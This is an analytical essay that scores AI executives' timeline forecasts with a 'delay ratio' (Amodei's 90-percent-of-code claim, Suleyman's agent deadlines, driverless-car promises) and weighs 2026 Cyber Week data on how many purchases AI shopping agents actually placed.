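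Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This shows no great skill, because predicting little change over a year or two is easy, but it does mean that people could badly underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right about the economy. Most panellists also underestimated adoption, though by much less than they underestimated mathematics. They expected AI to help with 4 percent of work tasks, and it helped with 5.7 percent. That figure counts any help from AI, however, and none of the scored questions covered how many people would let an agent act for them.

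The scored questions also don't cover messy everyday jobs, apart from Cotra's parties and weddings. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, looked for evidence about these jobs. He moved his AGI forecast about a year earlier, partly because useful coding agents had arrived sooner than he expected. These agents won over many programmers in December 2025, the same month that Suleyman spoke to Husain.

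But he found no test that could tell whether AI was improving faster at tidy tasks or messy ones. His best evidence was a handful of experiments, including one in which the company Andon Labs had an AI manage a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also bought 120 eggs that couldn't be cooked in the café's kitchen, and on some days it missed the deadline for ordering food. After two months, the café's bank balance had dropped from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés lose money, so even this result is hard to judge without a human manager to compare it with.

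## Company leaders' short deadlines and how they turned out

Todd found company leaders' forecasts only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That rule would have worked pretty well over the 18 months to October 2026.

If the rule is sound, applying it to Suleyman's deadlines gives a more realistic range. Testing it requires dated statements in the speakers' own words, because later retellings often change the deadline or the claim.

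### Where the dates come from

Company leaders see models that nobody outside the company has used, and they know what their engineers plan to build next. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 was internal, so the company's staff had reason to expect fast progress in mathematics before anyone else did.

Some leaders also have a method for making their forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained his in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In 2019 and 2020, he and some colleagues at OpenAI noticed that AI systems get better at all kinds of tasks when they have more data and computing power. The models they measured had cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they bet that the pattern would hold for models costing billions. They predicted that within five years AI would earn billions of dollars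 and help people write code, and it did. Extending the same trend, Amodei expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in another two, three or maybe four years. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent and acknowledged that if he was wrong, people might laugh at him for the next ten years.

Amodei gave both a mechanism and a probability for that forecast, which most leaders don't do. The evidence for the method is weaker than it sounds, because he was recalling his own successful prediction after the event. His range of dates was also wider than Anthropic's, and almost all of it was later. He predicted two to four years from March 2025, which means March 2027 to March 2029. In the same month, according to the AI safety group Redwood Research, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected such systems in "late 2026 or early 2027".

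Company leaders also see AI's effects mainly at their own companies. Anthropic's engineers have its newest models and strong reasons to use them, so a change that reaches them this spring may take years to reach a bank.

Company leaders also have products to sell. In September 2024, Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, had just launched a line of AI agents and wanted "a billion agents with our customers in the next 12 months" (Fortune, 2024). Salesforce's shares rose 5.4 percent that Thursday, their biggest one-day gain in almost four months. Nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the agents, but gains like this can give chief executives a reason to set ambitious targets.

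By contrast, a leader who misses a date suffers little for it. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* points out that "a few years" is a convenient deadline, close enough to tempt people but far enough away that most will have forgotten the promise by then. In early 2025 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all said human-level AI was about that far away. Suleyman took more of a risk by forecasting six months, since people can still remember the forecast when the time is up.

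These pressures don't always favour early dates. A prediction that AI will soon do lawyers' work may please investors but alarm the law firms that buy the software. A forecaster with a motive can still be right, so the forecasts have to be judged by whether they come true.

### What "90 percent of the code" meant

A delay ratio compares how long an event took with how long the forecaster expected:

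delay ratio = (arrival date − statement date) / (predicted date − statement date)

A ratio of 1 means the event came on time, 2 means it took twice as long as predicted, and 0.5 means it took half as long. If the event hasn't happened yet, today's date replaces the arrival date, and the ratio is a lower bound that rises until the event happens.

Amodei made his best-known short-term forecast in the same March 2025 talk. He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025.

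Suppose he meant the code at Anthropic. In the autumn of 2025, Redwood Research judged that the prediction had not come true, though AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept. By late January 2026, Fortune (2026) considered it largely true of Anthropic, which had said that its own model wrote almost all of a new product, Claude Cowork. The event thus arrived somewhere between seven and ten months after the forecast. Measured against the six-month deadline, the delay ratio is

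7/6 ≈ 1.2 to 10/6 ≈ 1.7

and against the three-month one it is 2.3 to 3.3.

If he meant code in general, the forecast did much worse. Fortune put AI's share at about 20 to 40 percent in most other businesses in January 2026, up from almost nothing three years before. By then, ten months after the forecast, the ratio was already above 1.7, and these businesses were less than halfway to 90 percent. If businesses in general haven't reached 90 percent by December 2026, 21 months after the forecast, the ratio will be above 3.5 for the longer deadline and above 7 for the shorter one.

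Amodei's forecast looks more accurate on a third reading, which counts all the code written, including code that is later thrown away. Redwood Research notes that AI wrote a larger share of the scripts engineers ran once and discarded than of the code they kept. If a team keeps 1,000 lines, 600 of them written by AI, and AI also writes 3,000 lines of throwaway scripts, AI has written 60 percent of the kept code but 90 percent of all the code (3,600 of 4,000 lines). A company could therefore reach 90 percent on time without changing how it builds its main product.

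| What "the code" covers | When AI reached 90 percent | Ratio to six months | Ratio to three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic keeps | between autumn 2025 and January 2026 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| Code at businesses in general | not by January 2026 | above 1.7 by then | above 3.3 by then |
| Everything at Anthropic, scripts included | unknown, possibly on time | possibly 1 or less | unknown |

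Press reports also changed the forecast. Within days, Fortune (2025) changed "the code" to "all the code produced", which rules out the narrow reading. Ten months later, Fortune's January article gave the deadline as "six to nine months". With a nine-month deadline, the ratio at Anthropic would be 0.8 to 1.1, so the same event would count as on time.

It is unclear whether Amodei's forecast was about Anthropic alone or applied more broadly. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests he was thinking of his own company. But he was answering a question about AI's effect on employment, for which only the broad reading is of much interest. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, seems at least half right to complain that the claim quietly became one about Anthropic after the deadline passed.

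Even the narrow success meant less than it sounded, because typing code was never the slow part of the job. Redwood Research cites Anthropic employees who estimated that AI was speeding them up by only 20 to 40 percent when it already wrote much of their code.

### Altman, Benioff, Musk and Anthropic

The forecast closest to Suleyman's subject came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that AI agents "may" start to "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. This forecast can't be refuted, because someone who thought the outcome 30 percent likely could also have written "may".

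As a prediction, it was roughly right for programming, where coding agents won over many people in the last month of the year. It was too early for most companies, which in mid-2025 were barely using agents outside a few trials. Altman later drew a similar distinction in TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, saying that OpenAI was "roughly right" about the technology but that he misjudged its effect on jobs. He had let an AI answer some of his messages under the name "Sam's AI" but gave up almost at once, mainly because he found that he wanted to keep dealing with people himself. The quality of the replies had little to do with it.

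In 2025, when he already had some results, Benioff said Salesforce was "remarkably on track" for a billion agents by the end of the year, with 5,000 customers using them, according to AllMind AI's *Salesforce Says AI Is Doing 30% of Its Coding and Customer Service*. That would have required 200,000 agents per customer. After the deadline, people quoted revenue rather than the number of agents. An analyst told SiliconANGLE (2026) in February that Agentforce, the agent product, was bringing in $800 million a year, and the Miami Herald reported that it had passed $1 billion by May. If $800 million came from a billion agents, customers would be paying 80 cents per agent per year, so Salesforce either was nowhere near a billion or was counting something very small as an agent. The business still grew quickly, and a customer deciding whether to buy the product in 2024 would have been wrong to assume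 that missing the target would mean the product had failed.

Elon Musk has made such forecasts more often. In 2020 he predicted that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. Later he expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Intelligibberish reports that he predicted human-level AI by the end of 2026, after several years of saying "next year".

A rolling forecast like this has a curious property. If someone says "within a year" every January, and the event finally comes at the end of the Nth year, the delay ratios are N, N − 1 and so on down to 1. Their average is

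(N + 1) / 2

Six such forecasts would have an average ratio of 3.5, but the last would be exactly right, and the forecaster will probably want to be judged on that one. Scoring only the first or only the last would be misleading. Taken together, the six show that the forecaster's "next year" tells readers almost nothing about the date.

Anthropic's expectation of Nobel-level systems by early 2027 is still open. Anthropic's statement included no test for the prediction, but Redwood Research proposed counting it as failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do nearly all of the work of AI research, nearly all remote scientific work at most companies, or the vast majority of remote office jobs. In autumn 2025, Redwood's author gave the prediction about a 6 percent chance.

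Redwood also worked out the intermediate milestones. By September 2026, AI would have to make research engineers about five times as productive and usually complete tasks that take an engineer many months. By December, it would have to fully automate research engineering. Public evidence suggests slower progress. In September, OpenAI's automated "research intern" was doing well-defined tasks that take a few days.

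But progress was also faster than Redwood expected. The trend it relied on pointed to a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure for the 50 percent horizon was 27 hours, and AI passed 3 hours on the 80 percent horizon in April. By then Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, was reporting that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. So 6 percent now looks too low, though Anthropic's date still looks too early.

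### Suleyman's own earlier dates

Suleyman had been predicting when agents would arrive for more than two years before he spoke to Husain. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online shopping platform within a few months. The AI would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, while a person approved some steps and signed the papers. He thought something like this "could be as little as two years away", which would have been July 2025.

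Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a summary of a podcast, reports that in December 2025 he still expected it within two years. This differs from Musk's rolling deadline because "as little as two years" gives an earliest date and "within two years" gives a latest one, so both can be true of an event in 2027. In between, he had told Rosenberg that it would happen in the next five years, "certainly before 2030". The three statements are consistent, but only because the first committed him to very little. If AI passes the test in December 2027, it will have taken 2.2 times as long as the two years that made the headlines in 2023.

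Suleyman's forecast for simpler actions was better. In the transcript of his conversation with Rosenberg, *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*, he gave substantive reasons for his date. A question put to a chatbot has hundreds of acceptable answers, he said, but booking a restaurant means checking two calendars, finding a free table, signing in and paying, and each step must be exactly right and in the right order. Models were becoming more precise with every tenfold increase in computing power, and he thought tasks like this needed two more such increases. He therefore estimated that it would be "2 years before we have systems that can really take actions". Digital Trends (2024) dates a clip of the remark to 24 June 2024, so the forecast was for about mid-2026.

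By then agents were taking actions. Programmers had relied on them for months, and browser agents that could shop had been on sale since early 2025. The date he predicted was right or a little late by ordinary standards, but nobody has shown that agents meet the 99 percent standard he set in the same conversation.

Mid-2026, six months after December 2025, was also the earliest of the three dates he gave Husain. Over a year and a half, his date for useful agents hardly changed, though he extended the end of the range by a year. This counts in his favour, because a forecaster who only wanted attention would probably have moved the date.

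His next forecast, in February 2026, was much bolder. He told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. He said of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

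Reports soon presented Suleyman's forecast about tasks as a forecast about jobs. Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were out of luck. Michael Davis of the University of Technology Sydney (2026) described Suleyman as giving workers the same 18 months before AI completely absorbed their jobs. Davis also noted that Suleyman had warned against overhyping AI ten days before the interview came out, and objected that such claims rely on vague words like "intelligence" and "autonomy".

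In June Suleyman said that AI would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months but would automate mundane tasks. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) calls this a reversal, and *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) describes him as the latest of several leaders to walk back such comments. The part about jobs was only a correction, since he had never said that AI would take them over. But he did retreat about four months into his 12-to-18-month forecast, because "mundane tasks" is a much smaller claim than "most, if not all, professional tasks".

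The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for forecasts like this one: people underrate what other people's jobs involve. A manager, for example, sees the finished contract but not the phone calls behind it. Amodei also worries about office work, but his claim is narrower and allows much more time. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reports it as a warning about some entry-level jobs.

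The table lists the forecasts so far. The last column gives a lower bound for any event that had shown no public sign of happening by early December 2026.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Stated test | State at the deadline | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans within five years | 2025 | none | not met | above 1.2 |
| Suleyman, July 2023 | AI that turns $100,000 into $1 million, in "as little as two years" | July 2025 at the earliest | $1 million | not met | above 1.7 |
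| Suleyman, mid-2024 | systems that can "really take actions" | mid-2026 | 99 percent accuracy | in use, but not shown to be 99 percent accurate | about 1 for use; above 1.2 for accuracy |
| Benioff, September 2024 | a billion agents with customers | September 2025 | the number | no evidence that it was met | above 2.2 |
| Altman, January 2025 | agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | December 2025 | none | true of some programming | about 1 for programming; above 1.9 for most companies |
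| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of "the code" | June to September 2025 | 90 percent, of unspecified code | not met | 1.2 to 1.7 at Anthropic; above 3.5 in general |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Nobel-level AI in most disciplines | early 2027 | none precise enough to settle it | open | |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | most white-collar computer tasks automated | February to August 2027 | none | open | |

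A lower bound of 1.2 means that the event is at least 20 percent late. It may arrive next month or in thirty years. Even a badly wrong forecast has a bound of almost exactly 1 if its deadline passed yesterday.

### Driverless cars, the longest record

AI agents are too new to show how large a delay ratio can become. Driverless cars have a longer record, and they resemble agents because both act in the world without a person watching.

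Musk promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive for 2017, then hands-off driving and a million robotaxis for 2020, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026). He also promised that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would run without supervision, but when it launched in 2025, the cars had safety staff on board. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected most of its rides to be autonomous by 2021 and private car ownership to be nearly over by 2025.

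Zimmer's first forecast allowed five years, and ten have passed, so its delay ratio is at least 2. His second allowed nine years, so its ratio is at least 1.1. The second was surely the worse forecast despite its lower minimum ratio, because private cars show no sign of disappearing, while most Lyft rides could conceivably be driverless within a decade.

The technology behind these forecasts was real. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Google's project became Waymo, which did not open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. By 2026 Waymo was selling such rides in several American cities, but people still drove the great majority of car trips themselves.

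Rare failures explain much of the wait. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do at least as well, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, by the same arithmetic that required 299 straight successes to show 99 percent reliability. One smooth ride across Austin is negligible evidence by comparison. A single bad failure can also undo years of work. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a little over a year later.

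The comparison with self-driving cars is probably too pessimistic for shopping agents. Buying the wrong scarf injures nobody, so a company can sell an agent with a success rate that would be unacceptable in a car, and can learn from millions of minor mistakes. Software can also reach every customer at once, whereas Waymo has to map cities and buy vehicles. The comparison is closer on permission, because a shopping agent needs a shop's consent much as Waymo needs a state's permission to carry passengers.

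Self-driving cars also show that many years can pass between a demonstration and a service, and between a service and everyday use, even when the people forecasting "soon" have ridden in a working prototype. A company leader who had watched an AI agent buy the right present in December 2025 was in a similar position.

### What lists of failed predictions leave out

Keenable's list contains 44 AI predictions by 30 people, from 1950 to 2025, and all 44 failed. Keenable included only failed predictions, so the list doesn't show how many forecasts the same people got right or how often AI forecasts fail in general.

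Keenable acknowledges this, and also that some of its grading is harsh. It includes Altman's hedged forecasts and Benioff's sales target. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given probabilities, but Keenable graded only the early dates he considered plausible.

Only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic. Much of this imbalance comes from the rules for inclusion rather than from people's optimism, because a prediction qualifies only after its deadline has passed. For example, AI researchers gave a median date of 2054 for solving a famous mathematics problem. They were probably wrong by decades, but their forecast won't be eligible until 2054.

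Scorecards that count successes are better, but their success rates depend on when they are checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had graded five of them, one as correct (that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025) and four as wrong, for a success rate of 20 percent. Three of the six open forecasts were on track, and if only those three come true, the rate will be 4 out of 11, or 36 percent.

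Short deadlines come due first, so early scores are biased against the forecasters as a group. Suppose ten leaders predict the same event, one within a year, one within two years and so on up to ten, and it happens in the middle of the fifth year. After four years, there are four misses and no hits. A year later, there are four misses and six hits, even though the longest deadline was more than five years after the event.

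Forecasts that proved too slow are easy to find. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Nobody could have used tone to tell Schmidt's forecast from the ones that fail.

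The best-known example involving agents is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving. In October 2025, when others were calling 2025 the year of agents, he said it would take a decade to make them work as well as an employee or intern. By early 2026 he had changed his mind about programming and was saying that coding agents had started to work in December 2025. If his forecast were applied to coding agents alone, the wait would be two months instead of the predicted 120, a delay ratio of about 0.02. But his forecast was about agents that could do a whole job, and for those it may still prove right.

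Early and late errors can be compared fairly by counting doublings, using the absolute value of log₂ of the ratio of actual to predicted time. An event that takes twice as long as predicted and one that takes half as long are then both one doubling off. Amodei's claim about code, on the broad reading, is at least 1.8 doublings off so far. The researchers expected the mathematics result to take 29 years, and it took 21 months, if the proof holds up. Their ratio is 0.06, so they were off by about four doublings.

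### Does "six months" mean six to eighteen?

Todd's rule amounts to a delay ratio between 1 and 3, and the clearer results in the table fit it. Amodei's forecast has a ratio of 1.2 to 1.7 if it referred to Anthropic's own code and is measured against the later deadline. The ratio is about 1 for Altman's forecast, in the case of programming, and for Suleyman's 2024 forecast of agents in ordinary use. Amodei's broader claim doesn't fit, unless businesses' use of AI has risen much faster since January than anyone has reported. For most of the other forecasts, the lower bound on the ratio is under 3, so they are compatible with the rule but can't yet confirm it.

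The forecasts that did well were about what a company's own models could do or what its own programmers did with them, while those that did badly could only come true if thousands of other businesses changed. Todd's evidence also leans toward AI companies' own results, since most of what he scored was benchmarks and those companies' revenue.

He also looked back over only 18 months, which limits the delays he could have found. If a leader said "six months" at the start of that period, the event either took at most three times as long as forecast or had not happened by the end. No completed delay could exceed 18 months, which is the top of his range. He may have allowed for forecasts that had not yet come true, but a rule based only on completed ones would make leaders look more punctual than they are.

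The leaders may also have forecast well because they are always optimistic rather than because they had inside knowledge, and one good period isn't enough to tell which. Someone who always says "very soon" will do well whenever progress is unusually fast, as it was in 2025 and 2026. Car executives had the same habit ten years earlier, and their forecasts turned out badly.

It is also unclear how to extend the rule to longer deadlines. "Six to 18" could mean that what leaders promise takes up to three times as long as they say, or that it arrives up to a year late. Amodei seems to think in the second way. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". A one-year delay lengthens a ten-year wait by only 10%, but it triples a six-month one.

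For Suleyman's three deadlines, counted from December 2025, the two versions give:

| His deadline | If it takes up to three times as long | If it slips by up to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, June 2026 | June 2026 to June 2027 | June 2026 to June 2027 |
| 12 months, December 2026 | December 2026 to December 2028 | December 2026 to December 2027 |
| 18 months, June 2027 | June 2027 to June 2030 | June 2027 to June 2028 |

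Todd's rule turns "six, twelve or eighteen months" into a range of mid-2026 to mid-2030 if the delay is treated as a multiple, as it is in the delay ratio. If the delay is treated as a fixed length, the range ends in mid-2028. Amodei's narrow ratio of 1.2 to 1.7 gives almost the same range as the fixed delay, from July 2026 to the summer of 2028.

The shorter range seems more reasonable for the agent itself, because Microsoft controls its own software much as Anthropic controls its own code. It is harder to defend for purchases, which also require a shop to allow the agent and a customer to stop checking the basket. For such purchases, the leaders' record consists mostly of lower bounds on the time needed.

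## Buying Christmas presents with an agent in 2026

In early December 2026, Suleyman's Christmas forecast has about three weeks left, but the busiest shopping days of the season are over. Several companies have published data on Cyber Week, which ran from Thanksgiving on 26 November to Cyber Monday on 30 November. Their figures range from AI playing some part in a fifth of all online spending to AI placing about one order in 6,150, mostly because they measure different things.

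### Visits, influence and orders

Forter's *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) distinguishes AI-referred visits, AI-influenced purchases and agent orders. If someone asks ChatGPT for a warm scarf and clicks on a link to a shop, that is an AI-referred visit, whether or not it leads to a sale. If the same person reads the advice, closes the app and buys the scarf from another shop the next day, that is an AI-influenced purchase, because AI played some part in it. In an agent order, the agent itself fills the basket and completes the checkout.

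| Quantity | 2026 figure | Rough share of online sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI-referred visits | up 91% on Cyber Monday in the US | at most about 2% |
| AI-influenced purchases | $75.8 billion worldwide in Cyber Week (forecast) | 21% |
| Agent orders | 197 times the 2025 peak season's on one network | well under 1% |

The figure for visits comes from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe counts people clicking on links, so it presumably misses orders that Muse places in its own browser. The 2 percent in the table is an estimate based on Bain's finding that AI assistants supplied less than 1 percent of retailers' web traffic and Adobe's finding that each such visit brought in about twice as much revenue as an ordinary one.

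Growth in these visits has slowed sharply. Adobe also gives a two-year increase of 1,373 percent, so visits multiplied by 7.7 in the year to Cyber Monday 2025 and by 1.9 in the year after. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, measured a rise of 123 percent this year, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026), and 67 percent for the United States alone, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). Adobe and Salesforce have different customers, so their figures needn't agree.

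Visitors who came from an AI source on Cyber Monday were 72 percent more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17 percent a year earlier. This doesn't show that AI persuaded them, because someone who has compared televisions with a chatbot arrives at the shop closer to a decision than someone who tapped on an advert.

Influence is much harder to measure than visits. Before the season, Salesforce projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide Cyber Week spending. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* had attributed that amount to AI over the whole 2025 season. A purchase can count whether AI chose the present or only suggested a matching pair of gloves, so the total could be large even if shoppers delegated very little.

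Surveys have the same problem. The National Retail Federation found that 59 percent of American shoppers planned to use AI for that weekend's holiday shopping (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). Agents placed so few orders that nearly all of these shoppers must have placed their orders themselves.

A fourth quantity is visits by the agents themselves. Commercetools, whose software runs online shops, reported that these quadrupled in a month (Lagonsin, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, 2026). An agent that compares prices at forty shops makes forty visits and at most one purchase, and the shopper may then buy the item without the agent. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that retailers can't tie such visits to sales, and only orders bear directly on the Christmas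 forecast.

### The orders agents placed

Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops and looks for signs of an agent in the orders it screens. During Cyber Week it saw 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. In the week to 29 November, Muse placed 53 percent of the agent orders it saw, Elon Musk's Grok 19 percent and ChatGPT 18 percent. About 80 percent went through the shops' ordinary web pages and the rest through a checkout protocol.

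The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly, though a few very large purchases raise the agent average. According to Forter, 72 percent of agent orders were under $200, so many cost about as much as a present. Travel orders averaged $509. 虎嗅网's *美国黑五消费* (2026) suggests that agents are most useful for expensive, complicated purchases, because people can order simple things like paper towels themselves in a minute.

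Stripe's figures show a similar surge. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that spending through agents was 95 percent higher than on the previous Friday and that 49 percent more people used them. A third of those people were buying through an agent for the first time. The rest had done so before, which suggests that their earlier purchases went well enough.

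None of this shows what share of all orders came from agents, but the available estimates are all small. Lichtenberg cites two. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found agent orders at 55 percent of the online retailers in its Black Friday sample, but they made up well under 1 percent of purchases. Adyen, which processes payments, put agents at less than 0.5 percent of its transactions from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. The article from 虎嗅网 gives 0.4 percent of online orders and 0.2 percent of their value, without naming its source.

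The lowest figure, one order in 6,150 (0.016 percent), comes from *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026), first published on Manic's blog, No Hacks. It is about 1/25 of 0.4 percent. It is unclear from the headline whose orders were counted, so this is a poor figure to quote as a share of all online shopping.

Most of these companies have something to sell, and they benefit if retailers think agents are about to matter. Forter advises shops not to block agents and offers to distinguish legitimate agents from fraudulent ones. Stripe runs the wallet that Muse uses, and Adyen earns money when people buy online, with or without an agent. These interests are a reason to be wary of the growth rates and to trust the small shares more. Retailers' own accounts are also consistent with the small shares. According to Wahba, Target's chief executive told analysts in November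 that agents were behind only a small amount of sales.

### Why the shares differ

The shares are calculated from different totals. Adyen also handles payments in physical shops, where agents don't buy anything, so if its total includes those payments, agents' share of its online payments is higher than 0.5 percent. A share of all American online orders would include Amazon's orders in the total, although Muse can't buy there. The share would be higher than either of these in a network of shops that accept agents.

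Accertify's 55 percent has a different kind of denominator, because it counts shops. A shop qualifies with a single agent order. If agents place a share s of orders and a shop receives N orders, the chance that at least one came from an agent is

1 − (1 − s)^N

If agents place 0.4 percent of orders, a shop that receives 200 orders has a 55 percent chance of getting at least one from an agent. If they place one in 6,150, the shop needs about 4,900 orders for the same chance, which a medium-sized shop could easily receive on Black Friday. Most shops can therefore receive orders from agents even when agents place a very small share of all orders.

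Forter's figures also depend on how well it detects agents. An agent that uses a checkout protocol identifies itself, but one that clicks through a shop's pages can look like a customer with a browser, and a single-use card looks much like any other card. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and Forter first detected it in the week of 21 September. Either nobody used Muse at Forter's shops for nearly two weeks, or Forter needed time to recognise it. The share of detected agent orders that went through shops' own pages rose from 15 percent in early September to 80 percent in late November. Muse explains much of that change, but better detection may explain some of it.

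The 0.4 and 0.2 percent figures also can't describe the same orders as Forter's averages. If agents place a share s of orders and their average order is R times as large as everyone else's, their share of the money is

s × R / (1 + s × (R − 1))

By Forter's averages, agent orders are about 2.2 times the usual size, so 0.4 percent of orders would be about 0.9 percent of the money. For that share to be only 0.2 percent, agent orders would have to be about half the usual size. The unnamed source must have counted different shops from Forter, different agents, or both.

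Adobe put American Cyber Week spending at $48.6 billion, or roughly 500 million orders at $98 each. Agents would have placed about 2 million of those orders if their share was 0.4 percent, but only about 80,000 if it was one in 6,150. The lower number is hard to reconcile with the reported use of Muse. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing The Next Web, reports that roughly a quarter of Muse's 10 million users shop through it. If Muse placed half of the 80,000 orders, fewer than one in fifty of those shoppers bought anything with it in the busiest week of the year. That is possible if "shop" mostly means browsing, but it seems more likely that the true share is closer to Adyen's figure.

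### How 197-fold growth can leave a tiny share

The growth in agents' share of orders is the growth in agent orders divided by the growth in all orders. Forter's total volume rose 19 percent, so agents' share on its network rose about 166-fold. If the share reached 0.4 percent, agents had placed about one in 41,000 orders the year before. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 orders in a week would usually have had none from an agent.

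The 2025 figure is also an odd starting point because Muse, the agent behind half of this year's orders, didn't exist then. If Forter missed some agents in 2025 that it would recognise now, the true growth was less than 197-fold. Agent orders multiplied by 16 between the first week of September and late November, but some of that rise is seasonal, since people buy far more in late November anyway.

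### Could a shopper do it?

On the loosest reading, the forecast only required that a person could buy a present with an agent's help by Christmas. People could already do that when Suleyman spoke, so the forecast deserves little credit for being right in this sense.

A more interesting reading requires the agent to choose the present and pay without anyone approving the final basket. Muse doesn't do this in normal use. Since it placed more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network, a person approved most of the orders in these counts. If Adyen's customers use the same mix of agents, fewer than about one in 400 of Adyen's transactions could have been autonomous. OpenAI's Wallet was supposed to make such purchases possible in the United States from November by letting agents pay within limits set in advance. If it works as announced, an American shopper can now do what Suleyman described.

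Husain works in London, where it is less clear whether an agent can buy presents unsupervised. Meta has launched Muse only in the United States and Canada. OpenAI opened Operator, its first browser agent, to British subscribers in February 2025, but designed it to ask before buying. Husain could have bought a present with a supervised agent well before the interview. Buying one with an autonomous agent would require Wallet, or something like it, to work with a British card and a British shop.

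Copilot Actions, the Microsoft agent that prompted the conversation, placed few, if any, of the agent orders that Forter identified over the holidays. It isn't among the six agents on Forter's list, which account for all of those orders after rounding. Forter may have mistaken some of its orders for a person's, because the agent used an ordinary browser. Still, it was Microsoft's competitors that brought shopping agents to millions of people in 2026.

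### Did it work reliably?

Visa's test, in which 57 percent of the shopping trips ended well, is the best public evidence on errors. 凤凰网 adds that in 54 percent of the failed trips, the agent decided to buy something anyway. This means that in about 23 percent of all trips the agent failed at the task but still decided to buy, and in about 20 percent it failed without buying anything, which is annoying but costs the shopper little.

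With the earlier example's gain of $10 for a correct present and loss of $40 for a wrong one, an unsupervised agent with these results would lose the user about $3.50 per trip, even if only wrong purchases counted as losses. These agents still needed supervision and fell far short of Suleyman's 99 percent.

The test may overstate agents' ability because it didn't include real payments, which can fail too. It may also understate it, because its averages don't show how good the best agent was and choosing a television for a stranger is harder than ordering a particular book. Agents surely do better when the user names the item, provided the shop allows them access. Human Forward tested 200 sites and found that about half of large retailers and popular brands didn't allow AI assistants to complete a purchase. 凤凰网 describes one case in which Muse failed to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone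 and, after 17 hours, suggested that the user order them from Amazon.

Order counts alone can't show whether agents buy presents reliably, because they include wrong presents. Return rates would help, but people also return many of the things they choose themselves. Salesforce estimated that shoppers had already returned 14 percent of the online purchases they made in November and December 2025. Many returns are because of size or a change of mind, not a mistake by the shopper. An agent whose purchases were returned 14 percent of the time could therefore be as good at shopping as its user, though it would look far from 99 percent reliable. A fair test would compare return rates for similar goods bought by agents and by people.

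### Was it ordinary?

Buying Christmas presents with an agent was not common in 2026. Agents placed less than 1 percent of orders by every estimate above. Even if all of Muse's estimated 2.5 million shoppers completed a purchase, they would be less than 1 percent of the population of the United States and Canada.

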